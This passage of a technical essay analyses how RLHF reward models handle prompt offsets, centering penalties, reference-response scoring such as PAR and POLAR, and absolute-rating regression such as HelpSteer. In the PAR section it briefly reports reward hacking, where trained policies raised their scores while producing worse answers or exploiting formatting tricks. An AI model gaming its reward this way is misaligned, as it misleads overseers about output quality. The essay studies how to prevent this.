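Hong and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. In its easy comparisons, the better response also has the more attractive style, while in the hard ones the worse response does.

| Weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
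|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

In the paper's abstract, Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5 percent on complex tasks, which matches the hard column. Overall accuracy did not improve, because the model lost about as much on easy comparisons as it gained on hard ones. This pattern suggests the penalized model relies less on style. Losing accuracy on easy comparisons to gain it on hard ones can still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite a finding from RM-Bench's creators that accuracy on hard comparisons best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward model will perform, while accuracy on easy ones barely predicts it.

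Another group, Skywork, had already released the plain model in this comparison, so some of the difference could come from how each group trained its model. That part is probably small, since the model with the smallest penalty scores nearly the same as Skywork's.

### Shorter answers after reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. In a smaller run, with ArmoRM again as the judge, the policy trained on the penalized reward model kept improving, while the one trained on the plain reward model leveled off in the second half of training. In the larger run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with each of the 8-billion-parameter reward models and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

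| Policy | Average answer length | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59 |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41 |
| Trained with the penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02 |

The abstract describes this result as 40 percent shorter output and a 7 percent higher win rate. The 7 percent is relative, and the difference from the plain reward model is 0.6 percentage points. That is weak evidence of better answers, because there is only one figure per policy and no margin of error. The drop in length is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. It also fits the RM-Bench results, if length is one of the style cues the penalized model relies on less.

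A better-placed zero point cannot explain these results either. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, so any offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out. During the larger run, rewards ranged from about −11 to −5 under Skywork's model and from −1 to 1 under the penalized one, but this difference in level had no effect on what the policies learned.

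### The length of hidden vectors

Hong and colleagues credit the gains to the penalty's effect on the internal vector whose varying length they blame for poor results on unfamiliar data. The last layer computes a score from this hidden vector, h, and a weight vector, W:

r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. They found that the length of W stays close to 1 in training. To widen the gap between two responses, the network must therefore move their hidden vectors apart. The distance between these vectors did grow under the plain loss, and it became more uneven from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues argue that this growth is what makes the lengths vary too much. With the penalty, the lengths varied less and stayed in a similar range on all the test sets.

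They also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors occupies. It was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench for the plain 8-billion-parameter model, and 33.5 and 33.6 for the penalized model. They interpret the plain model's jump as a sign of overfitting.

This account concerns how large and variable the scores become, not prompt offsets. Its emphasis on length also seems overstated. In the plot for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hidden vectors have lengths between about 174 and 186. At a fixed angle, going from the shortest to the longest raises a score by only 7 percent. In the corresponding Llama model, the range is about 2 percent. Most of the difference between two scores must therefore come from the angle, and the uneven lengths may be more a result of overfitting than a cause.

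### Noisy training data

Restraining large scores may help most when the training labels are poor. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without human judgments. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two, treated the beginning as the prompt and the true continuation as the preferred response, and used continuations of other passages as rejected responses. They also penalized the square of every score, which they call centering, although it is a ridge penalty.

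With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best overall gain on the RewardBench 2 benchmark during training was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without. But in each of three groups of tasks, the best gain was slightly higher without the penalty: 16.9 against 16.4 points in mathematics, 5.9 against 5.7 in safety, and 8.6 against 7.4 in the rest. This is possible because each figure is a separate peak, and the unpenalized model reached its peaks at different times. All these gains are also somewhat larger than they would be on new data, because the peaks were chosen using the benchmark itself.

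The difference was clearer in best-of-n sampling on grade-school mathematics problems. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small number of drafts and then fell below that of picking a draft at random, whereas with the penalty it rose and leveled off. Prompt offsets don't affect best-of-n sampling, so centering itself cannot explain the difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes bad responses with abnormally high scores, which are more likely to appear as the number of drafts grows. A ridge penalty plausibly does this, but the pair-sum penalty would not do it directly.

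### Why the results are compatible

*BaseReward* and Hong and colleagues tested penalties of very different strength. In *BaseReward*, the weight on the squared average score of a pair goes up to 0.4. In Hong and colleagues' main experiments, it is at most 0.001, even if they used the stronger penalty that their printed gradient implies. By this measure, the strongest penalty in *BaseReward* is at least 400 times as strong as theirs. A heavy penalty can distort the weights of useful features, as in the polish example, while a light one may only curb overconfidence.

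The labels differ too. ArmoRM's labels are always consistent with each other, so they put no upper limit on the gaps between scores, and a mild penalty has more to correct than it would with labels from inconsistent raters. The choice of test also matters, because Hong and colleagues' penalty would appear to have no effect if you looked only at the overall RM-Bench score.

### When the offset does affect accuracy

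A prompt offset can indirectly affect pairwise accuracy if a reward model's scores become labels for further training. Xu and colleagues' method does this to make up for having few comparisons per user. It scores a large pool of single responses, labels high-scoring ones as good and low-scoring ones as bad, and trains a new model on these labels and the original comparisons. The cutoffs are the same for all prompts, so an arbitrary offset produces wrong labels.

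In four settings on HelpSteer2 and Reddit, the centering penalty alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points for users in the training data. Adding the pool of single responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty.

Xu and colleagues also test whether scores are comparable across prompts by checking whether the preferred response from one pair outscores the rejected response from another. A smooth version of this measure improved in all 70 of their penalized runs. But the measure assumes that a preferred response is better than a rejected one even when they answer different prompts. In the running example, B's better response has a true quality of 1 and A's worse response has 2, so the true scores pass only three of the four tests, while the centered scores pass all four. The assumption suits their method, which needs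 to predict whether a response would win its own comparison, but it makes the measure unsuitable for judging whether a reward model correctly scores A's responses above B's.

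## What does scoring against a reference response fix?

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards, using a reference response y_ref to the same prompt. Each response then gets its lead over the reference:

a(x,y) = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref).

A prompt offset raises both scores equally, so it cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lead is the log-odds that a rater would prefer y to y_ref, so a response with a lead of 0 would be preferred half the time. Comparisons within the prompt identify the lead as long as they connect the two responses.

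Scoring against a reference response preserves every difference in score between responses to the same prompt, and it works on new prompts. It also gives all members of an ensemble the same zero point for a prompt, which a centering penalty guarantees only on the training pairs.

### Leads on different prompts

Suppose the reference response has a true quality of 2 on prompt A and 0.5 on prompt B. Two responses to A, of quality 3 and 2, have leads of 1 and 0 over the reference. Two responses to B, of quality 1 and 0, have leads of 0.5 and −0.5. Ranking by lead puts B's better response above A's worse one, although its true quality is one unit lower.

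The leads are correct, since B's better answer does improve on its reference and A's worse answer only matches a much better reference. But the difference between two leads on different prompts equals the true difference in quality between the answers minus the difference in quality between the references. The difference between the references is 1.5 units here, and no comparison within A or within B reveals it. Subtracting the reference's score replaces an arbitrary offset with the unknown quality of the reference.

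If both references had quality 2, the four leads would be 1, 0, −1 and −2, which is the right order. A reference with the same quality on every prompt would be a real counterpart to Glickman's phantom player. Without one, we can use leads to tell whether a new policy improves on an old one on each prompt, but not which responses are good enough to show a user.

### One constant for the whole dataset

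An early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), also normalized rewards, in a way that is easily confused with scoring against a reference response. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices of the best of four continuations of a text. They then shifted and rescaled its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all prompts and samples from the initial language model. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, and the normalization kept the scale consistent.

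*Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, did the same with demonstrations written by its labelers, because shifting the rewards does not change the loss. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which replicates the summarization work, computes the mean score of the reference responses and stores it as a bias in the reward model's last layer.

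That bias is a single number, but the loss allows a different shift for every prompt. The table applies both kinds of subtraction to the three score functions from the first section, using the references of quality 2 and 0.5.

| Score function | Minus the references' mean score | Minus each prompt's own reference score |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | A: 1.75, 0.75; B: −0.25, −1.25 | A: 1, 0; B: 0.5, −0.5 |
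| Each prompt's scores sum to zero | A: 0.75, −0.25; B: 0.75, −0.25 | A: 1, 0; B: 0.5, −0.5 |
| True quality, with B raised by 4 | A: −0.25, −1.25; B: 1.75, 0.75 | A: 1, 0; B: 0.5, −0.5 |

Subtracting the mean preserves the reward model's differences between prompts, right or wrong, while subtracting each prompt's reference score gives the same result for all three functions.

Rafailov and colleagues blur the distinction when they say that earlier work used a human completion as a baseline, which amounts to a one-sample estimate of β log Z(x). That term varies by prompt, so their description fits the right-hand column, while the summarization and InstructGPT papers describe the middle one. Standardizing each training batch by its own mean and standard deviation also leaves the prompt offsets in place. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) traces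 this practice to Ziegler and colleagues.

### Contrastive rewards

Subtracting a reference score from the reward changes only the prompt offset, so the best policy under the usual KL-penalized objective stays the same. For example, if β is 1 and the initial policy picks prompt A's two responses equally often, the best policy picks the better one with probability 0.731, with or without the subtraction. Any benefit must therefore come from how the subtraction affects the process of training toward that policy.

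Most of these experiments use PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. The critic has to learn each prompt's offset before it can tell a good response from an ordinary one. Subtracting a reference score removes that task and can reduce the variance of the updates.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled k responses to each prompt from the initial policy and scored them. During PPO, they subtracted each prompt's average score from the reward. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's responses with those from ordinary PPO, and human annotators decided the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent or called a tie.

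| References per prompt (k) | Harmlessness: wins minus losses (points) | Helpfulness: wins minus losses (points) | UltraRM win rate on dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 54.4 |

The first two columns use about 100 prompts each, so their margins have standard errors of 7 to 9 points. The last column, scored by a separate reward model, UltraRM, on 500 prompts, shows a smaller gain. The paper also reports gains on summarization for all three values of k. But for k = 1 and 3, the contrastive policy loses more often than it wins if the printed win and loss rates are read in the order that fits the other rows.

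Even the clearer results don't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because Shen and colleagues also rescaled the reward. They found that subtracting shrinks the rewards and slows learning, so they multiplied the result by a factor λ, the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive one. Multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL weight β by λ. λ also depends on the constant offset in the reward model's scores, which the subtraction was supposed to remove. If the two running means are 2 and 0.5, λ is 4. If the reward model had scored every response 10 units higher, λ would be 12 / 0.5 = 24, and the policy would move much further from where it started.

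Shen and colleagues argue that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Subtracting a fixed constant per prompt cannot do this at the optimum. They also report larger gains on "challenging" prompts, which they define as those where the initial policy's responses get low raw scores. Some of those prompts may have a low offset rather than being difficult.

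### The log-sigmoid transform

The offset does change the best policy if a developer bends the reward curve, for example to stop a policy from chasing ever higher scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such curve from a definition. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference, and they want the policy to produce responses that are likely to be good. The reward that achieves this is

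u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)).

Substituting u into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(y preferred to y_ref | x)^(1/β),

where π_ref is still the policy before training. With β = 1, this is the distribution of the initial policy's responses given that they beat the reference.

The running example shows why the reference has to be inside the curve. Suppose a developer applies log σ to the raw scores for B, with β = 1 and two equally likely responses. If the scores are the true 1 and 0, the best policy picks the better response with probability 0.594. If the reward model's offset puts both scores 4 units higher, the probability falls to 0.503, because the curve is almost flat there. If the offset puts them 4 units lower, it rises to 0.725. With the reference of quality 0.5 subtracted first, the probability is 0.622 whatever the offset. (A reward model trained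 on accept-or-reject labels would need no reference, since those labels fix the zero themselves.)

The transform rewards further improvement less once a response is good. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probability 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the smaller increase seems safer.

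Scoring against a reference also gives a principled way to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats the references with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Adding raw rewards treats the two responses as equally good, because their log-odds have the same sum. Adding log-sigmoids multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgments are independent, this product is the probability that a response beats the references on both.

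The reference determines where the curve bends. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the initial policy and trained two small predictors for the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They used these to estimate the 85th percentile, which served as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". Such a refusal is plausibly about equally harmless on every prompt, so it comes closer than most references to being equally good on all of them.

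In PPO runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a range of KL weights, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the initial policy. This held under evaluation by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on tricks that the reward model scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional.

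An ablation on the helpfulness task is consistent with the algebra. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse performance than using the raw reward.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and average over M references:

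r_RL(x,y) = (1/M) Σ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref^m)).

Fu and colleagues call this Preference As Reward (PAR) because it is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the response beats a reference according to the reward model. The log-sigmoid and PAR curves both flatten far above the reference, but only PAR also flattens far below it. Raising a response from three units below the reference to two units below adds 0.92 to the reward under the log-sigmoid and 0.07 under PAR. A policy that starts out much worse than its references would learn slowly under PAR. Fu and colleagues avoid this by taking the references from the initial policy, so that the policy's responses start out scoring close to the references, where the PAR curve is steepest.

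They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with ten reference responses per prompt. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained model's responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in PPO | Reference for each prompt? | AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 50.0 | 4.56 |
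| Raw score | No | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | No | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | No | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid with 85th percentile | Yes | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| PAR | Yes | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The raw reward led to reward hacking, where the policy's scores kept rising while its answers got worse, with some becoming impressive-sounding nonsense. PAR prevented this, but so did rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which uses no reference. At any point in training, this rescaling and the standardization above it each apply the same shift and scale to the scores for every prompt. The main difference is that dividing by the full range gives much smaller rewards than dividing by the standard deviation, so the KL penalty counts for more. Fu and colleagues used a small KL weight, 0.005, and found in a separate test that raising the weight from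 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Much of PAR's lead over the raw reward may therefore come from smaller rewards, which give the KL penalty more influence, rather than from the reference. The poor result for the log-sigmoid is also hard to compare with that of Wang and colleagues, who tested methods over many KL weights.

Better evidence that the reference helps comes from an ablation in which Fu and colleagues applied the sigmoid to uncentered scores. The win rate was substantially lower than with PAR, even when PAR used only one reference per prompt. PAR worked about as well with one reference as with ten.

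On a second dataset, PAR kept PPO stable for two models that collapsed with the raw reward, but made little difference for a third, Qwen3-4B. Its effect was smaller under GRPO, which removes prompt offsets itself and has no critic to disrupt. With Qwen3-4B and GRPO, the raw reward gave a slightly higher final win rate, about 0.84 against PAR's 0.81.

PAR's outputs are probabilities only if the reward model's estimates are well calibrated. In the first experiment, the outputs tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 over the reference response, and became unreliable above that.

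### A reward model that reads the reference

In all these methods, the reward model scores each response separately. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces POLAR, a reward model that takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate as input and outputs one score, r(x, y_ref, y).

Pretraining needs no human labels. Two responses come from one language model and a third from another, and POLAR learns to score a response higher when the same language model wrote the reference:

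L = − average of log σ(r(x, y_A1, y_A2) − r(x, y_A1, y_B)).

For fine-tuning, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

Both losses compare scores only under the same prompt and reference. Adding any constant c(x, y_ref) to the scores changes neither loss, so POLAR has a free offset for every combination of prompt and reference, whereas an ordinary reward model has one for every prompt. The losses also don't set the score of a response identical to the reference to zero. A developer could cancel the offset by subtracting that score, r(x, y_ref, y_ref), but training does not include such identical pairs, and the paper does not test the subtraction.

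POLAR also measures how close a response is to the reference, not whether it is better. If the reference for A had quality 2, a close imitation could outscore the response of quality 3, so the method depends on good references.

Scoring against a reference works well when the reference is good. On one benchmark, the top-ranked response served as the reference and models had to order the next two. The 7-billion-parameter POLAR ordered them correctly on 81.0 percent of science and mathematics questions, while the best of five conventional reward models reached 54.8 percent, with or without the reference in its prompt. In reinforcement learning, POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. The best conventional reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, raised it to 49.6.

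An ablation with another policy, InternLM3-8B, separates the ingredients:

| Training of the policy | Average with 1.8B reward model | Average with 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Conventional reward model | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reward model that reads a reference, no pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Scoring against the reference adds 1 to 2 points, and pretraining adds another 2 to 3. Training the policy directly to imitate the same references left its average at 56.4, so the gain does not come only from access to good answers.

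### Judges that compare with a reference

A language model judge can also compare each response directly with a reference, usually giving a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the expected reward is σ(a), the same quantity as in PAR, but each verdict is a single noisy sample.

The choice of reference depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Writing-RL* (2025), a method for training models on long-form writing, compares the policy's text with a high-quality reference. Judges tend to favor whichever text comes first, so the method puts the policy's text second to make winning harder. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the base model's own answer as the reference and the base model as the judge, because the aim is only to check that answers have not become less helpful. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language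 Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge compares the answer with a high-quality reference and writes a critique that must not reveal that a reference exists.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares each response in a group with one randomly chosen reference response from the same group. With 8 responses and each pair judged in both orders, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 56 needed to judge every pair. However, each reward then depends on which response was chosen as the reference. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, gives this dependence as a reason to prefer pointwise scores.

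With a reward model, that dependence is harmless within a prompt, because changing the reference shifts all leads equally. With a judge, changing the reference can change which response ranks higher. Suppose the judge prefers response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1. With response 3 as the reference, response 2 wins and response 1 loses, although the judge prefers response 1 to response 2 in a direct comparison. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such cycles are rare between whole models when GPT-4-Turbo is the judge. Model rankings still depended strongly on the choice of baseline, and the inconsistency grew as models got closer in quality.

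*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of judge and, as the title indicates, favors references of middling quality. This may be because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a response 3 units above the reference wins 95 percent of the time. Measuring its lead to a given precision then takes about 5.5 times as many verdicts as it would with an evenly matched reference.

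References can also help a judge without fixing a zero point for its scores. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges consult a good answer while evaluating others. References from frontier models made weaker judges much more accurate, and high-quality human-written references helped stronger judges too. Policies trained with these judges performed about as well as those trained with ArmoRM.

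### What a reference costs

Scoring against a reference requires at least one extra response and one extra scoring pass per prompt. Ten references for each of Fu and colleagues' 33,000 prompts come to 330,000 responses. For a training run, these can be generated in advance, but a filter that scores responses to new prompts has to generate references as it runs. Wang and colleagues avoid generating references by predicting the reference score from the prompt, but any part of the offset that the predictor misses stays in the adjusted score.

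The zero also depends on who wrote the reference. Human-written references can vary in quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers gave the top overall rating to only 23 percent of the human-written Reddit summaries, and on news articles they preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. References from a language model also vary, because the model does better on some prompts than on others. Using the average score of many of its responses as the reference sets the model's mean score to zero on every prompt, which is again a centering convention. Replacing that model with a better one lowers every response's lead over the reference, even though the responses being scored haven't changed.

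References add noise too. If the reward model's errors on different responses are independent with variance s², the lead over a single reference has variance 2s². With m averaged references it is

s²(1 + 1/m),

so the variance is 1.33s² with three references and 1.1s² with ten. Errors that a response shares with its reference cancel, as the offset does, so the true cost may be lower.

An error in the reference score shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so under plain subtraction it doesn't affect their ranking or the best policy. Under a curved reward such as the log-sigmoid, the error does change the best policy. If the reward model overrates A's reference by one unit, the log-sigmoid's best policy picks the better response with probability 0.650 instead of 0.594.

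For comparisons across prompts, the subtraction can do more harm than good. Let v be the variance of the prompt offsets and w the variance of the references' average true quality from prompt to prompt. If these and the scoring errors are all independent, raw scores have an error variance of v + s², and leads have w + s²(1 + 1/m). The subtraction helps only if

v > w + s²/m.

If a reward model happened to learn the true qualities of A and B, v would be 0, and subtracting the reference scores would make a correct ranking wrong. References are probably more useful on HelpSteer2, where reward scores differ between prompts far more than human ratings do, because references drawn from its responses should be of similar quality.

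## What does training on absolute ratings identify?

A rating of a single response is evidence of how good that response is, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot provide. A reward model trained on ratings therefore has no free offset. Its scores estimate the average rating that a particular group of raters would give, and they are comparable across prompts only if those raters applied one standard to every prompt.

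To train such a model, a developer first asks raters to score each response on a Likert scale, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A language model then processes the prompt and the response. A regression head, which is a linear layer, turns the hidden vector at the last token, h(x,y), into a predicted rating,

r(x,y) = w·h(x,y) + a.

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant a and usually the language model itself to minimize the average of (z − r(x,y))², where z is the rating. This loss is pointwise because each term involves only one response.

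### From written scores to a regression head

The method grew out of *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which trains a language model to answer at a requested level of quality, humor or toxicity. This training needed scores for large datasets that had no human ratings, so Dong, Wang and colleagues trained a second language model to predict them. The second model wrote the scores as text, for example "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", and learned with the ordinary next-word loss. That loss teaches a model how likely each score is, and SteerLM takes the most likely one. If raters would give a response a 9 with probability 0.4, a 6 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.3, the prediction is 9, although the average rating is 6.9.

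In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the written scores with a regression head, which they found worked better. They also had about 200 annotators score 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rating each response independently of the others to the same prompt.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five scales in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, but had at least three annotators rate each response. They used it to train reward models with 70 and 340 billion parameters and one output per attribute. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM, which Hong and colleagues used as their gold judge, to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets and then to learn from preferences how much each rating should count.

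### What squared error recovers

Let m(x,y) be the average rating that the pool of raters would give to a response. For any prediction r, the expected loss on that response is

E[(z − r)²] = Var(z) + (m(x,y) − r)².

The first term is the raters' disagreement, which the prediction cannot change. The second is zero only if r equals m(x,y). With enough ratings and a flexible enough network, minimizing squared error therefore recovers the average rating of every response, including the prompt offset. Even a prompt with one rated response contributes to the fit.

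Suppose that raters use the scale in the same way for prompts A and B, and that one rating point happens to equal one unit of quality. The average ratings are then 3 and 2 for A and 1 and 0 for B. The pairwise loss could not distinguish the three score functions in the first section, but squared error can:

| Score function | Scores for A | Scores for B | Pairwise loss | Squared error above the minimum |
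|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Each prompt's scores sum to zero | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.582 | 3.25 |
| True quality, with B raised by 4 | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 0.582 | 8 |

The ratings also fix the score's unit, which is now a rating point instead of a unit of log-odds. A one-point lead does not by itself imply any particular preference probability. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, and these comparisons show roughly how the two units correspond. The responses differed by one point in helpfulness in 58 percent of slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93 percent of strong preferences.

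Scores from the regression models usually stay between 0 and 4, while the project's best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that developers can filter data with a fixed cutoff on regression scores but not on Bradley–Terry scores.

A model trained on absolute ratings learns the average of the ratings that remain after cleaning. In HelpSteer2, if three annotators disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more rated the response, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would become 4, 4 and 4, so the model would learn a 4 although the five annotators' average was 2.8. About half of all annotations were left out of the final dataset. Keeping only the closest ratings makes the labels more consistent, but it also moves them from the average opinion toward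 the majority's.

Squared error does not recover the spread of opinion either. A response that everyone rates 2 gets the same score as one that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 3. When the HelpSteer2 researchers needed probabilities for each rating, they had to assume a spread. They used a Beta distribution around the predicted average, with a single setting for how widely ratings scatter.

### Is a 4 on one prompt better than a 2 on another?

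Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper that a response with a Bradley–Terry reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another, because Bradley–Terry training does not determine the offset for each prompt. They write that with their regression model, the response scored 4 is better. Its predicted rating is higher, but a higher rating means a better response only if raters hold all prompts to the same standard.

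Raters may instead judge a response by what its prompt allows. The average rating is then

m(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x),

where q is quality on a common standard and b(x) is the raters' leniency toward the prompt. Suppose the best possible answer to A has quality 4, while B is a harder question whose best possible answer has quality 2. If raters give the best possible answer a 4 and subtract a point for each unit that a response falls short, B's responses get 3 and 2, the same as A's. If the best possible answer to B has quality 1, they get 4 and 3.

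| How raters grade | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for both prompts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Against the best possible answer (A: 4, B: 2) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against the best possible answer (A: 4, B: 1) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A regression model reproduces whichever row the raters supply. In the second row it treats A and B as equal, just as centering does, and in the third it ranks B's better response above both responses to A. More ratings of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because adding any function c(x) to the quality q(x,y) and subtracting it from the leniency b(x) leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Ratings therefore identify the sum of quality and leniency, but not how much of a prompt's average rating comes from each.

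The HelpSteer2 guidelines encourage grading relative to the prompt. The top helpfulness rating is for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". In the worked examples, one prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, and the reply "No" gets a 4. A list of nearly twenty ways to prevent and treat eczema gets a 3. "No" is the better response in the sense that it does everything its prompt asked. That ordering is useful for discarding responses that fall short of the request, but less suitable for choosing the responses that contain the most useful information.

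Of the five attributes, complexity comes closest to a common standard, since its scale runs from language a child can follow to language that takes an expert to write. Verbosity is explicitly rated relative to the prompt, so two responses of equal length can get different ratings if their prompts call for different amounts of detail.

The guidelines leave some cases to the annotator. For tasks that a language model cannot do without internet access, they rank an honest refusal above an invented answer but don't specify whether the refusal deserves a 4, as the best reply available, or a 1, because the user still lacks the information. Annotators could always order the two replies correctly and still disagree by three points about the refusal's score.

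HelpSteer2 also had annotators rate the two responses to a prompt one after the other, to calibrate the scores. That should make the gap within a prompt more accurate, but it may also lead annotators to grade each response against the other. If a rating were half an absolute grade and half a grade relative to the pair's average, the two-point difference between A and B would shrink to one point, while the gap within each prompt would stay at one.

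This may partly explain why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that average ratings hardly differ between prompts in HelpSteer2 but do in the original HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently. Another possible explanation is that one language model wrote all four responses to each HelpSteer prompt, whereas the two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt always come from different sources, so more of the variation in quality in HelpSteer2 is between responses to the same prompt. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

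### Raters with different standards

Dong and colleagues note that some annotators are also stricter than others about giving full marks, and they suggest that training a model on many people's ratings averages out these differences. It does if items are assigned to annotators at random, because the model then learns quality plus the average leniency of the whole pool, which is the same constant for all prompts.

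If strict raters get some kinds of prompts and lenient raters get others, their standards become part of b(x). Suppose specialists who mark half a point low rate prompt A, and generalists who mark half a point high rate prompt B. The average ratings are 2.5 and 1.5 for the two responses to A, and 1.5 and 0.5 for the two responses to B, so the prompts appear to differ by one point instead of two.

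*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a related problem, in which raters' state when judging shifts their choices in one direction on certain kinds of prompts. Because the shift is systematic, a reward model is likely to learn it. That analysis concerns comparisons, where a shift that affects both responses equally cancels. In absolute ratings, such a shift would enter the score in full.

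Statisticians can estimate raters' standards along with quality. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model for ranking language models from such scores. In this model, the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1 are

θ − δ − α − τ_k,

where θ is the ability of the language model that wrote the response, δ is the difficulty of the prompt, α is the severity of the rater and τ_k is a threshold for that step of the scale. To separate severity from difficulty, the raters' assignments must overlap, for the same reason that a sports league needs a chain of matches between all its players. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, and any two of them rarely rated the same samples.

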